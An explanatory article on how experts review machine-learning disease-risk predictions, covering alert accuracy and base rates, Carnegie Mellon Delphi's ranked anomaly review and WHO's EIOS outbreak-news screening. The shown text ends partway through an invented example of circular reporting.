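# How experts review machine-learning predictions of disease risk before public health action

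## What a disease-risk prediction is and what an expert can add

A disease-risk prediction is a statistical or machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a disease or other health threat is to affect a particular place, group of people or animal population within a given time. Health agencies use these estimates to decide where to spray against mosquitoes, vaccinate or send outreach workers, and which herds to cull. A qualified person usually assesses the model's output before anyone acts on it, and this assessment is called expert review.

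Suppose a model predicts cholera outbreaks in some districts in the coming month, and a health officer with one rapid response team must choose where to send it. *How Google Earth AI's planetary intelligence is supporting global public health* (Matias and Howell, 2026) describes a cholera forecasting model that Google evaluated with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa, and suggests that officials could use better forecasts to move rehydration supplies to where people will need them. Google reports that the model was over 35% more accurate than standard ones. That is encouraging, but it gives the officer little help in judging the prediction for any single district. How much to trust that prediction depends on several separate properties of the model, and on whether the officer knows something about the district that is missing from the data.

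### Scores, alerts and how to measure them

The basic output of such a model is a risk score, a number for how likely the harmful outcome is. Software often turns the score into an alert, a yes-or-no flag triggered when the score passes a set threshold. *Early warning and response system (EWARS) for dengue outbreaks* (Hussain-Alkhateeb, Kroeger and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool of this type for health districts in Brazil, Malaysia and Mexico. Each week staff enter case numbers and indicators such as temperature in a spreadsheet, which computes the probability of an outbreak and shows a 1 in the alarm column if the probability crosses the threshold and a 0 otherwise. An officer who looks only at the 1 cannot tell whether a district is just over the threshold or far above it.

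Ranking ability, which statisticians call discrimination, is the extent to which places that go on to have an outbreak receive higher scores than places that do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen district that had an outbreak scored higher than a randomly chosen district that did not. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the districts it scores at 30% should have outbreaks.

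*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the order of the cases and the AUROC unchanged, but a district at 60% would drop to 0.6%. A good ranking may be enough for an officer who will certainly send one team somewhere, but an officer deciding whether to send anyone at all also needs calibrated probabilities. Some scores are not meant to be probabilities. *Avian influenza risk mapping in India using machine learning* compares places with recorded outbreaks against sampled background locations where nobody had confirmed that the disease was absent, and cautions that its scores may partly reflect how intensively an area reports.

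Alerts have their own measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks that receive an alert. Specificity is the share of outbreak-free places that receive no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it matters most to the person who receives an alert. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among all cases scored.

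### A thousand districts

Suppose 20 of a country's 1,000 districts will have an outbreak next month, a base rate of 2%. A model with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of the 20 and misses four. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags a tenth of the other 980 districts, producing 98 false alerts. The officer therefore sees 114 flagged districts, only 16 of which will have an outbreak, so the positive predictive value is 14%. About six in seven alerts are false, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity both sound respectable.

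Bayes' rule gives the same result using odds. Before the model runs, the odds that a given district will have an outbreak are 20 to 980. An alert multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alert rate, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The new odds are 160 to 980, a probability of 14%. Since the multiplier stays fixed, the share of alerts that are right depends heavily on the base rate. If the base rate were halved to 1%, only about 7% of alerts would be right. The standard textbook example of this calculation is breast-cancer screening. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note that physicians asked for the positive predictive value often give the sensitivity instead, a mistake known as base-rate neglect.

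The same arithmetic applies to real systems. In the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, investigators sorted about 194,000 reports of possible cases, and 9.2% met the definition of a suspected case. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* reports that the sorting had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.2%. These are close to the invented model's figures, but because the base rate was higher, 49.4% of the validated alerts were right. *Evaluation of a Method for Issuing Warnings Pre-epidemics and Epidemics in Japan* reports a positive predictive value of only 2.5% for rubella warnings, despite a specificity of 99.2%.

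*Predicting Measles Outbreaks in the United States* (Ru, 2023) is a closer match to the thousand districts. It used earlier years' data to predict which US counties would have at least one measles case in 2019, as about 3.1% did. At a threshold of 0.20, a model built from decision trees had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. Of the counties it flagged, 35% had a case, which means it flagged roughly 72 counties correctly and 135 wrongly. A logistic regression, an older statistical method, ranked the counties almost as well (AUROC 0.900 against 0.926), but at the same threshold it flagged about 82 correctly and 590 wrongly. Much of that difference probably arises because 0.20 falls at a different point on each model's scale, so a reviewer has reason to distrust any threshold carried over from one model to another.

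Measuring accuracy also requires deciding what counts as a correct alert. In Yemen, an electronic warning system generated 2,075 alerts in 2013. According to *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance*, staff verified 1,561 as true, a positive predictive value of 75%, but only six of those were outbreaks. The share of alerts that led to outbreaks was therefore far below 75%. Sensitivity was hard to calculate in the same evaluation because complete data are difficult to obtain in an emergency.

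In this example, a reviewer checks all 114 of the model's alerts before they reach the team, keeping 90% of the true ones and dismissing 70% of the false ones. The table compares this reviewer with one who approves every alert and one who dismisses the same number at random. Fractions in the table are averages over many such months.

| What the reviewer does | Alerts kept | Outbreaks among them | Share of kept alerts that are right |
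|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every alert | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| Keeps 90% of true alerts, dismisses 70% of false ones | 43.8 | 14.4 | 33% |
| Keeps the same number, chosen by lot | 43.8 | 6.1 | 14% |

The skilled reviewer more than doubles the share of alerts that are correct and spares the team almost 69 wasted journeys. However, the reviewer also rejects 1.6 outbreaks that the model had caught, so together they catch 14.4 of 20 outbreaks instead of 16. This means the team avoids about 43 wasted journeys for each additional outbreak missed. Accuracy measures can't settle whether that is worthwhile, because it depends on the cost of a journey and the harm from a missed outbreak. The reviewer who approves everything adds a delay without changing which alerts the team acts on.

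None of the three can do anything about the four outbreaks that the model missed, because those districts never appear on the list. They are among 886 unflagged districts, about one in 220, so a reviewer who picked unflagged districts at random would probably have to check many to find one. Someone with a reason to suspect a particular district could find it at once, if the screen lets them open it. Some systems rank all cases instead of listing alerts, and leave the reviewer to decide where to stop.

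### What the reviewer may know

The skilled reviewer multiplies the odds of 16 to 98 by three (0.9 / 0.3), which gives the 33%. To do this, the reviewer needs information or reasoning that the model lacks. A reviewer who uses the same figures as the model in the same way will mostly repeat its mistakes. Worse, a reviewer who lowers a district's risk because it has been dry, when the model already includes rainfall, counts the dry weather twice.

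An expert can add information from outside the data. A laboratory may have cleared a backlog, so last week's jump in cases reflects late reporting rather than more disease. A road closure may have kept patients away from the clinic, so a district may have more cases than it reported. Outreach workers may have heard that a new and stronger drug supply has reached local dealers, weeks before any deaths are recorded.

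In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such knowledge helps. At a workshop in November 2024, they asked 114 US public health officials and modellers to forecast the coming influenza season in Pennsylvania, with five minutes for each question. Participants gave a 3% probability to hospital admissions peaking below 200, an implausible outcome to which a simple computational model gave 21%. They also did better than the model on the mix of influenza strains, giving a 25% probability to the range that proved correct, compared with the model's 6%. In their written reasons, they cited the match between vaccine and virus, falling vaccine uptake, competition from COVID-19 and changes in reporting.

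Both the officials and the model did poorly on the size of the peak, though. The peak was 4,318 admissions, more than three times the highest of the previous three seasons, and the officials had given the observed range a 5% probability and the model 7%. One official had reasoned that peaks were drifting downwards after reporting changes. Those changes were relevant, but the official drew the wrong conclusion from them. This is a common hazard, because it is easier to know that something has changed than to know how much it will affect the outcome. The officials' strain forecasts were also much narrower than the model's, a sign of overconfidence. The comparison covered one season in one state and used a deliberately simple model, so it supports only the modest claim that experienced people seem good at ruling out implausible outcomes and less good at saying how unsure they are.

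The model also has considerable advantages. It gives the same score to the same inputs every time, and it can score every district in the country before an officer has begun reviewing the first. Volume is a serious problem for human reviewers. The Yemeni system generated 126,555 alerts in 2017, nearly 350 a day, and detected five outbreaks that year.

### What the screen shows

To use outside knowledge, a reviewer needs something to compare it with. A review screen can show the score, its uncertainty, the reasons behind it, the raw data and the model's past accuracy, and it can let the reviewer record a decision and the grounds for it. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes an animal-health system that comes fairly close to doing all this. When an alarm goes off, the analyst receives a report with the day's alarm score (12 in the example, against a threshold of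 7), the scores of the previous four days, and half a year of counts plotted with the algorithm's behaviour over the same period. The analyst can quickly see whether the alarm follows a real rise or a single odd day, and whether the algorithm has been raising false alarms.

Many screens show much less. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 tools for use with individual patients and found that 68 gave a plain probability with no further indication of uncertainty. One sleep-apnoea tool, for example, shows "30.9% - low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, or that the patient has it on 31% of nights. The figure also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. A range of 29% to 33% would suggest a stable result, while a range of 5% to 95% would mean that the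 user should ignore it. A district map showing 30% is similarly ambiguous if nobody has written down what the 30% is a percentage of, and over what period.

Reasons are the element with the least certain value. A list of the factors that raised a score should help a reviewer spot a bad input, such as the laboratory backlog. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who receive AI advice, found mixed results for explanations, with several studies reporting that they made people more inclined to accept wrong advice. Without the record of decisions, an agency cannot learn which of its reviewers' reasons for their decisions were good. Hoyt and colleagues recommend that health agencies store officials' forecasts together with their reasoning and the eventual outcome.

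### Ways to combine judgement and score

Agencies combine model predictions with expert judgment in four main ways. In one, the score is advice, which the officer weighs with other considerations before deciding. In another, the model's recommendation takes effect unless a reviewer overrides it. When nobody has time to review a prediction, no team goes out under the first arrangement, but under the second the team goes where the model recommends.

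In pooling, people and models produce probabilities separately and a formula combines them, so there is no reviewer in the usual sense. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, did this for COVID-19 in the United States. The combined forecasts were more accurate than the models alone for cases and about as accurate for deaths. The fourth way is to send only some cases to a person, typically those with middling scores, and let software decide the rest. This saves reviewers' scarce time, but they never see the cases in which the model is confident and wrong. Evidence on this approach is thin. Among the 130 tools that Gray and colleagues reviewed, they found one whose developers had tested how an "unsure" output affected decisions.

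### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong and the available evidence would have shown the error. An officer who sends a team to a red district and finds no cholera has not over-relied on the model if no available evidence contradicted the alert. When 14% of alerts are right, most teams sent in response to one will find no cholera. Under-reliance means setting aside a model's output when it is right and following it would have led to a better outcome.

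One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than its evidence deserves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition that separates two resulting errors. A commission error is following a wrong alert, as when the officer sends the team even though the local clinic has phoned to say it is seeing nothing unusual. An omission error is overlooking a problem because no alert appeared, as when the clinic phones about an unflagged district and the officer does nothing. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in an experiment with drug-safety alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without software. The map may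 likewise make the officer less alert to the four districts the model missed than having no map would.

The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is at least as easy to produce. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. One version of the system was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. When participants' first answer was wrong and that system's advice was right, they switched only 12% of the time, against 55% with a system trained on balanced data, although the researchers had made both systems equally accurate. Participants seem to have noticed the lopsided advice and discounted it. Even so, their own diagnoses drifted towards dengue as the trials went on. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams of people answered quiz questions with AI help, the teams passed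 up 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right answer and abandoned 1.7% of the answers they had right on the AI's advice. Neither task closely resembles reviewing a cholera map, but both show that the same people can make both errors.

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the model is therefore not evidence of good or bad review. The two may agree because both are right, both are wrong, or the reviewer has stopped thinking. In the table above, the skilled reviewer and the one who chooses at random each reject about 70 of the 114 alerts, so they agree with the model about equally often, but the skilled reviewer reaches 14 outbreaks and the other reaches six. An agency could not distinguish between these reviewers by counting how often they override the model.

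To tell them apart, it would have to record each reviewer's own judgement before showing the score, and then compare both with what happened. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded the participants' own judgements first, though 20 also relied on lay people rather than specialists. Outside the laboratory, comparing judgements and scores with what happened is the harder step. Nobody visits a district after a reviewer has dismissed its alert, so a small outbreak there may never be detected. If a team does go and prevents an outbreak, the records will look the same as if the alert had been false.

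## Ranking unusual health data for daily review at Carnegie Mellon

The Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh collects and publishes US health data. Its reviewers once had tens of thousands of alerts a day to check, compared with 114 in a month for the health officer in the invented example. The group turned the alerts off and later built a ranked list instead. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which scores up to 5 million data points a day for three reviewers.

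### What a high score means

Delphi's scores measure how surprising an already reported data point is, rather than forecasting disease. A data point is one day's value of one measure in one place, such as the share of COVID-19 tests that came back positive in a particular county on Tuesday. A data stream is the series of these values over time. By 2023 Delphi was following between 200,000 and 300,000 streams, drawn from case counts, hospital admissions, insurance claims and mobile phone movements.

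A sudden jump in a data stream may come from an outbreak or from a change in how a hospital reports. The score can be the same in both cases, and a score of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance of either. The reviewer has to work out the cause.

Reporting faults matter to Delphi as much as outbreaks do, because other people use its data in their own work. In March 2022, Nevada's reported case counts spiked while actual cases were falling. Nobody caught the fault, and forecasts from several institutions showed false spikes.

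The officials, modellers and journalists who use Delphi's data wanted a person to verify every finding before they committed resources to it. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reviewer who knows that a sharp rise in hospital admissions comes from a new policy on how hospitals record them. The software could need several days of new data to adjust to the change.

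### Why reviewers gave up on alerts

Ananya Joshi, the computer scientist who led the project, had reviewed the alerts herself. *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* (Joshi, 2024) describes the usual method. The software predicts a value, subtracts it from the observed one, adjusts the difference for the data stream's normal variability and sends an alert if the result passes a threshold. This works tolerably well with a few thousand streams, but with 3 million data points a day, a threshold that picks out the most surprising 1% would produce 30,000 alerts daily.

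Delphi tried a stricter threshold, cutting the share flagged from 1% to 0.01%. However, most streams had only a few hundred days of history, too few to show what a one-in-10,000 day looks like, so the cut-off was partly arbitrary. Using one rule to set every stream's threshold made the software miss important events in streams that the rule fitted badly. Tuning hundreds of signals by hand was too tedious to keep up. Grouping the alerts didn't work either, because deaths usually rise after cases do, so the two alerts arrive at different times.

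Even a reviewer with plenty of time would have struggled to know where to begin, since trivial alerts looked the same as urgent ones. The numbers behind the alerts did not help, because each was relative to its own data stream, with no common scale for comparing a county that reports up to 10 cases a day with a city that reports up to 1,000. When the alerts a reviewer opened were unimportant, the reviewer could not tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was badly set. Tuning the thresholds to match reviewers' expectations favoured the kinds of anomaly they already knew about.

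People who receive too many unhelpful alerts tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. It also occurs outside Delphi. Coletta and Zhou (2019), in *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?*, describe the US national system for syndromic surveillance, which looks for signs of outbreaks in the symptoms and complaints that patients report at hospitals. The system generated about 35,000 alerts a week, and local versions could generate as many as 5,000. Coletta and Zhou, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), report that practitioners often ignored the alerts altogether.

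Delphi's reviewers also ignored the alerts and went back to searching by hand. They used a dashboard of raw values and chose where to look by intuition or by what they had heard on the news. According to the 2025 paper by Joshi and colleagues, the reviewers missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in measures that the dashboard did not display first. This was under-reliance on a large scale, but ignoring a list that nobody could finish was reasonable, even if some of its alerts were right.

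### From alerts to a ranked list

Staff at Virginia's health department experimented with rules for ranking alerts as early as 2008. Coletta and Zhou later ranked the national list by features such as the size of the count, its distance from the expected count and the number of recent alerts in the same county. They reviewed the top 20 and contacted the local site about anything unusual. The clusters they found included health workers exposed to the bacteria that cause meningococcal disease, and children who needed preventive treatment after contact with a bat at summer camp. Local staff already knew about some of them.

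Delphi needed a ranking that would work across hundreds of thousands of very different streams. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, Outshines, which the group has used since April 2023. Much like an alert, Outshines first calculates an expected value for each data point, using an average of the surrounding days in the same stream that gives the nearest days the most weight. It then measures how far the actual value is from the expected one, relative to how much that stream usually varies. It also gives extra weight to streams with more people and longer histories.

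The software next puts the results on a common scale. For each measure, it sorts places into groups of related regions and records each group's most extreme result on each day. It does this for the two weeks before the day in question and, for older data, the two weeks after. With 369 groups and 28 days, this gives about 10,000 recent extremes from across the country. A new data point's score depends on the share of those extremes that it exceeds, so a value reaches the top of the list only if it stands out even among the most unusual results of the past few weeks.

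Comparing each stream only with its own past would leave too many ties. If 250,000 streams each had 300 days of history, about 830 would set a record by chance on an ordinary day, and those records would all rank equally. In July and August 2023, the group's previous ranking method left about 14,000 points tied for first place each day. Outshines left about 21, and reviewers looked at the top 20 to 25.

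Ranking the data deals with the volume of alerts and the lack of a common scale. A reviewer can start with the most surprising data point in the country and stop at any time, knowing that the remaining points scored lower. Ranking only partly solves the problem of calm days. If the first ten rows are dull, the rest are probably duller, but a score that fails to measure what reviewers care about would also put dull rows at the top.

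Some evidence suggests that the score matches expert opinion. Joshi, Townes and colleagues asked 17 people who regularly use public health data to rank examples from real streams by importance. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 with those of Outshines, and no more than 0.13 with those of any other ranking method. However, the researchers had picked examples from different points on the Outshines scale, including points that the older method scored as ties, so the test favoured the new method. The test also can't show whether Outshines overlooks other things experts would want to see.

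The 2023 method might overlook slow outbreaks and small places. Its scores matched expert judgement poorly for turning points and for trends lasting more than a week, because the expected value rises along with a gradual trend. An outbreak that builds slowly could therefore score lower than a one-day reporting fault. The method also gives more weight to larger populations. Under the published formula, data for a county of 100,000 people must depart about 1.7 times as far from the expected value as data for the whole United States to get the same score, other things being equal. Delphi's experts wanted large populations to have priority at the time, but people who used its data had worried that small places would be neglected.

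### The review screen

The screen lists the data streams by score, one per row. Expanding a row shows a small map of the place and a line plot of the stream over time. The reviewer can add lines for the region that contains the place, neighbouring regions in the same group and smaller areas within the place. For example, a jump in one county while its neighbours stay flat might suggest a local reporting problem, while a rise across all of them looks more like disease.

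The reviewer then records the type of event (such as a problem at the data provider), its severity (low, medium or high), and whether the highlighted data point was really its source. The software only sets the order in which the reviewer sees the data. It doesn't send anything to health departments by itself or take any default action, so there is no recommendation to override.

The team added three more features one at a time. One was a set of filters that narrow the list by data provider, source or region. *Introducing FlaSH, Part 1* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2024) includes an account by Tina Townes, one of the reviewers, of why she needed them. One week she saw many anomalies in a county in Puerto Rico from Monday to Wednesday and formed a hypothesis about them. On Thursday she wanted to go straight to that county, but the old dashboard had no way to select it, and Thursday's list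 took no account of the earlier days.

The next additions were a national map and a panel of data sources, which summarise where high scores are concentrated. Each county's colour combines its own scores with those of its state and the nation, so a dark colour is a reason to look more closely but doesn't by itself establish that the county's data are unusual.

The last was a coloured strip under the line plot. Health agencies often revise their figures for weeks, and the scores change with them. The strip shows the average score for each past day across these revisions, and a separate figure shows how much the scores have varied. A reviewer can see whether an apparent event still appears after several rounds of corrections or depends on today's version of the data. This indicates uncertainty better than most of the clinical tools in the review by Gray and colleagues do.

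Reviewers can also group several findings into what Delphi calls a meta-event. In one case, a reviewer connected individual spikes from the ranking and noted that respiratory illness was repeatedly spiking in several counties in Puerto Rico that month.

### Three months of measurement

The team tested the system during three months of ordinary use. They introduced the new features in sequence, over phases of three to four weeks, and gave the reviewers no extra training. They had preregistered the study, publicly recording its design before it began, which makes it harder to choose flattering measures afterwards.

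With the new system, reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as with the old dashboard of raw values, and five times as many as with a prototype that showed the top-ranked streams as a plain page of plots. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two on the old dashboard. Time spent on each row generally rose as the team added features. Reviewers made no corrections to their records, compared with at least three during a similar period with the prototype. They recorded no meta-events with the old dashboard, two with the prototype and more with the new system, especially after the team added summary displays.

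Reviewers used filters 2.75 times a day on average, usually with a single condition. After the filters arrived, reviewers marked fewer rows as non-events because they could exclude sources that scored highly for uninteresting reasons, such as streams their providers no longer maintained. The share of displayed rows worth recording, which resembles positive predictive value, therefore rose partly because reviewers removed rows that the software had ranked too high.

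### What the 54-fold figure compares

The 54-fold gain was measured against people searching the data by hand after they had abandoned alerts, although the abstracts of both versions of the paper say the comparison was with traditional alert-based methods. The 2025 version labels this baseline a "Deployed Alerting System" but then describes reviewers inspecting data manually. The 2026 version more clearly calls it an exploratory dashboard. Joshi (2025), in *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, correctly identifies the baseline and reports a 53-fold gain "over the manual approach".

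Earlier tests of the ranking method help to put the figure in proportion.

| What reviewers used | What it was compared with | Gain in events found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Searching a dashboard of raw values by hand | 54 times |
| Full system | Prototype with a plain ranked list | 5 times |
| Outshines ranking, 2023 | Volunteers searching by hand in weekly meetings | 9.1 times |
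| Outshines ranking, 2023 | Random picks from thousands of tied outliers | 4 times |

Dividing 54 by 5 suggests that the plain ranked list was about 11 times faster than manual search, close to the 9.1 from 2023. The rest of the gain came with the new interface. The last row comes closest to testing ranking against alerts. For one week, reviewers looked at 10 points picked at random from those tied for first under the older method, and then at the top 10 from Outshines. They found about four times as many events in the Outshines list. The test was short and reviewers always saw the two lists in the same order, but a fourfold gain is probably a better guide than 54 to what an agency would gain by ranking the alerts it already reviews.

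The 54-fold figure is uncertain even as a comparison with manual search. Reviewers found only one or two events a session with the old dashboard, so a small change in that number would greatly change the ratio. The people who built the system also ran the study, which had three reviewers. The features were introduced one after another and no group kept using the old system, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from a month with more illness or more data faults. Delphi also assessed its reviewers on the study's measures, including how many events they recorded, which gave them a reason to record more.

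The other results can also be interpreted in more than one way. The researchers interpret longer time per row as deeper engagement, but each row also had more to look at. Both versions of the paper quote favourable comments from the Delphi blog by a reviewer, Townes, who is also a co-author. Her complaints on the blog are about an earlier dashboard that already listed anomalies, not about searching by hand. She also mentions that she used to write down interesting patterns in a separate notepad, so some of the increase in meta-events may reflect a better place to record them rather than better detection.

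The 2025 version mentions that nobody used the prototype to document events for the people who rely on Delphi's data, which makes the prototype a weak comparison for both corrections and meta-events. The 2026 version omits this detail. The 2025 version also reports a fivefold speed gain over the prototype in its main text but a sixfold gain in its conclusion, while the 2026 version gives only the fivefold figure.

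Recording events faster does not necessarily mean catching more outbreaks, because the recorded events included reporting faults as well as changes in disease, and one wave of illness crossing 20 counties could count as 20 events. The team re-examined the meta-events and found that they corresponded to notable public health events, which is the best evidence that reviewers were finding something real. Neither version measures how much earlier anyone learned of an outbreak or describes what a health department did in response.

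### Wrong records and unseen events

The 2026 version adds a discussion of false positives and false negatives to the 2025 version. False positives can come from the software, when it ranks an unimportant point highly, or from a reviewer who trusts the ranking too much and records an event that isn't there. Joshi and colleagues consider the reviewer's error unlikely, partly because nobody later changed a record. But a reviewer who accepted every high-ranking row without thinking would also leave a log with no corrections, since people correct a record only if they look at it again and notice a mistake.

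Reviewers' answers about the source of each event are more persuasive evidence that they were thinking. In about 14% of recorded events, the reviewer traced the event to a data point near the one the software had highlighted.

Joshi and colleagues expect missed events to be much more common than wrongly recorded ones. That seems right, since 49 rows out of 5 million data points is about one in 100,000. Reviewers may also anchor on the ranking, letting it set their expectations, and stop for the day after several uninteresting rows. The researchers suggest that analysing and classifying each event may reduce this effect, but they offer only anecdotal support. In the 2026 version, they conclude that the system improved accuracy, although they had no independent list of true events to measure accuracy against.

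AIhub's *Interview with Ananya Joshi* (2025) describes the team's plan to mix a few lower-ranked points into the daily list and measure how often reviewers disagreed with the ranking. If reviewers regularly recorded these points as events, the team would know that the ranking was putting important data too far down. The check's usefulness would depend on which points the team chose, however. If one in 1,000 of the unseen points were an event, five chosen at random each day would include an event only about once every 200 days, while reviewers would miss thousands of events daily. Points from just below where reviewers usually stop would probably give an answer sooner, but they would reveal little about slow outbreaks or small counties that rank much lower.

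## Screening outbreak news at the World Health Organization

Delphi's reviewers look for outbreaks in figures already collected, but the earliest sign of an outbreak may be a newspaper story. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) is a web-based system that gathers news and other public reports of possible health threats and sorts them for analysts. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads the initiative, which began in 2017, and developed the system with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. More than 110 member states were using EIOS by late 2025, according to *Public health round-up*. Medialdea Carrera, El Sabri and colleagues report in *Building the future of public health intelligence* (2025) that EIOS picked up nearly half of the public health events in WHO's African region from 2018 to 2023 before WHO received official notification.

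### From a news item to a decision

On 12 September 2023, staff at the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency used EIOS to detect an outbreak in India of Nipah virus, an often fatal infection that people can catch from bats. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps the agency follows in handling reports of such outbreaks.

EIOS processes hundreds of thousands of articles each day. According to WHO's *Collaboration* page, the software uses keyword rules in several languages to tag each article by topic, and extracts the places it mentions. Each team of analysts sets up a board, a saved set of filters that determines which articles the team sees. Korea's board delivered about 650 items a day to a team of eight.

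Next, the team triages the items. Of the 99,945 items the board delivered between June and October 2023, the team kept 2,844 as signals, meaning reports that might meet criteria such as an unusual event or a cluster of deaths. The team then tried to verify each signal by looking for official statements and writing to embassies and to National Focal Points, the offices that deal with WHO on each country's behalf. After verification and an assessment of the risk to Korea, 425 events remained, about one for every seven signals.

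Verification is a stronger form of expert review than rereading the same article because it can produce new evidence. A health ministry may have laboratory results that no journalist has seen. Experts still have to judge the ministry's answer. A government that fears travel or trade restrictions has a reason to play down an outbreak, and a country with few laboratories may truthfully report no confirmed cases because nobody has tested for the disease.

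The Korean team decides at a weekly meeting whom to tell about each event. It shared 35 of the 425 events within the agency and 96 outside it, some of them as travel health advice. WHO makes its own decisions in parallel. According to its *Alert and response* page, WHO carries out an initial risk assessment of every verified event and a more detailed one if the event may need its operational support. It then informs governments through a secure site or the public through its Disease Outbreak News. The Nipah outbreak appeared on the secure site on 28 September, 16 days after the Korean team detected it.

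Kim and colleagues found that the agency had detected eight events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. That average excludes seven events that the agency learned about from WHO, and counting those as zero lowers it to about 11 days. WHO may also have known about some of the eight well before posting them, since it checks events first.

### What version 2.0 automated

WHO released version 2.0 of EIOS to users at the end of September 2025 and officially launched it on 13 October. According to the November newsletter from EIOS (2025), the new version integrates artificial intelligence, new data sources and a more intuitive multilingual interface. WHO had earlier planned to upgrade the interface first and add advanced AI analysis in later releases. WHO and its partners have been developing tools, including ones that summarize groups of articles, automatically warn of unusual changes,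 transcribe radio broadcasts and score relevance based on examples that analysts have labelled.

The software still collects and sorts reports, and people still build the boards, choose which reports to pursue, contact the country concerned and assess the risk. In Ghana, for example, more than 50 users from health, veterinary, environmental and other agencies monitor, verify and share signals.

By September 2025, WHO's regional office for Africa had added a browser extension that classifies articles and highlights likely alerts on the analyst's screen (EIOS, 2025). Analysts can still read articles it doesn't highlight. The planned relevance score, however, would let users filter their feeds, so they could miss an article with a low score entirely.

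### Errors that no reviewer can see

When an analyst wrongly dismisses a report of a real outbreak as a rumour, a colleague can reopen it and correct the mistake. This is not possible for reports that the board's filters exclude, such as those of the four outbreaks missing from the health officer's list of alerts, because no analyst sees them.

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, found a filter error of this sort on its own board. Its duty officer screened articles from 56 chosen sources every weekday morning. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 35 of them were active when checked in December 2023. EIOS listed five of the others as inactive. The remaining 16 had supplied nothing for months, but EIOS had not marked them as inactive. Nobody had been routinely monitoring the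 sources, and to the officer, one that had stopped working looked the same as one with nothing to report.

The evaluation also compared the usual board with a much wider one, which had more than 1,000 sources. For two weeks in July 2023, the duty officer screened the usual board while an evaluator screened the wider one. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

| | Usual board | Wider board |
|---|---|---|
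| Articles to screen | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Signals captured, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Articles screened per signal | 76 | 2,222 |

The wider board captured one more signal and was typically half a day faster, but it had 31 times as many articles (the paper's abstract says 35). Keeping the narrow board was sensible, particularly given the risk of alert fatigue. The other four signals came from restricted official channels and the team's mailbox, so no EIOS filter could have captured them.

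However, the 20 signals were only those that the team had reported. A threat that the team never noticed would not have lowered either board's score, and Martín-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity may have been lower. The institute's daily meeting had a similar limitation, because six officers and their team lead discussed only the signals that the duty officer brought to them. They did not see reports that the officer had passed over or that the software had hidden.

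Analysts can estimate how many relevant articles a filter misses by reading a random sample of those it rejects. Suppose a filter displays 1,000 articles, 40 of them relevant, and rejects 30,000. Its positive predictive value is 4%, however many relevant articles it rejected. If analysts read 1,000 randomly chosen rejected articles and find two relevant ones, that suggests about 60 among all 30,000. The filter would then have displayed only 40 of roughly 100 relevant articles.

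This estimate is very rough because only two articles were found, and the filter's real sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 85%. Still, the analysts now know they may have a serious problem. The next step would be to check whether the team already knew about the events in the missed articles from other reports, since missing an article does no harm if the filter let through another about the same outbreak.

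A team can learn more from the same effort by sampling some groups of articles more heavily, as long as its calculations account for the uneven sampling. Language is an obvious way to group the articles. Medialdea Carrera and colleagues note that AI tools poorly support the languages of many regions hit hardest by outbreaks. Such checks would become more important if WHO introduces its planned recommender system, which is meant to learn from users' behaviour which articles are interesting. Users cannot click on an article they never see, so unless some articles were displayed at random, the system would get no evidence that it was wrong to hide one.

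### Ten articles and one rumour

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from the same source. In an invented example, an analyst's board shows ten articles about a deadly fever in one district.

| Articles | Published | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 local radio station's website | Monday | An unnamed resident |
| 6 regional news sites | Monday and Tuesday | The radio station |
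| 2 foreign newspapers | Wednesday | One of the regional sites |
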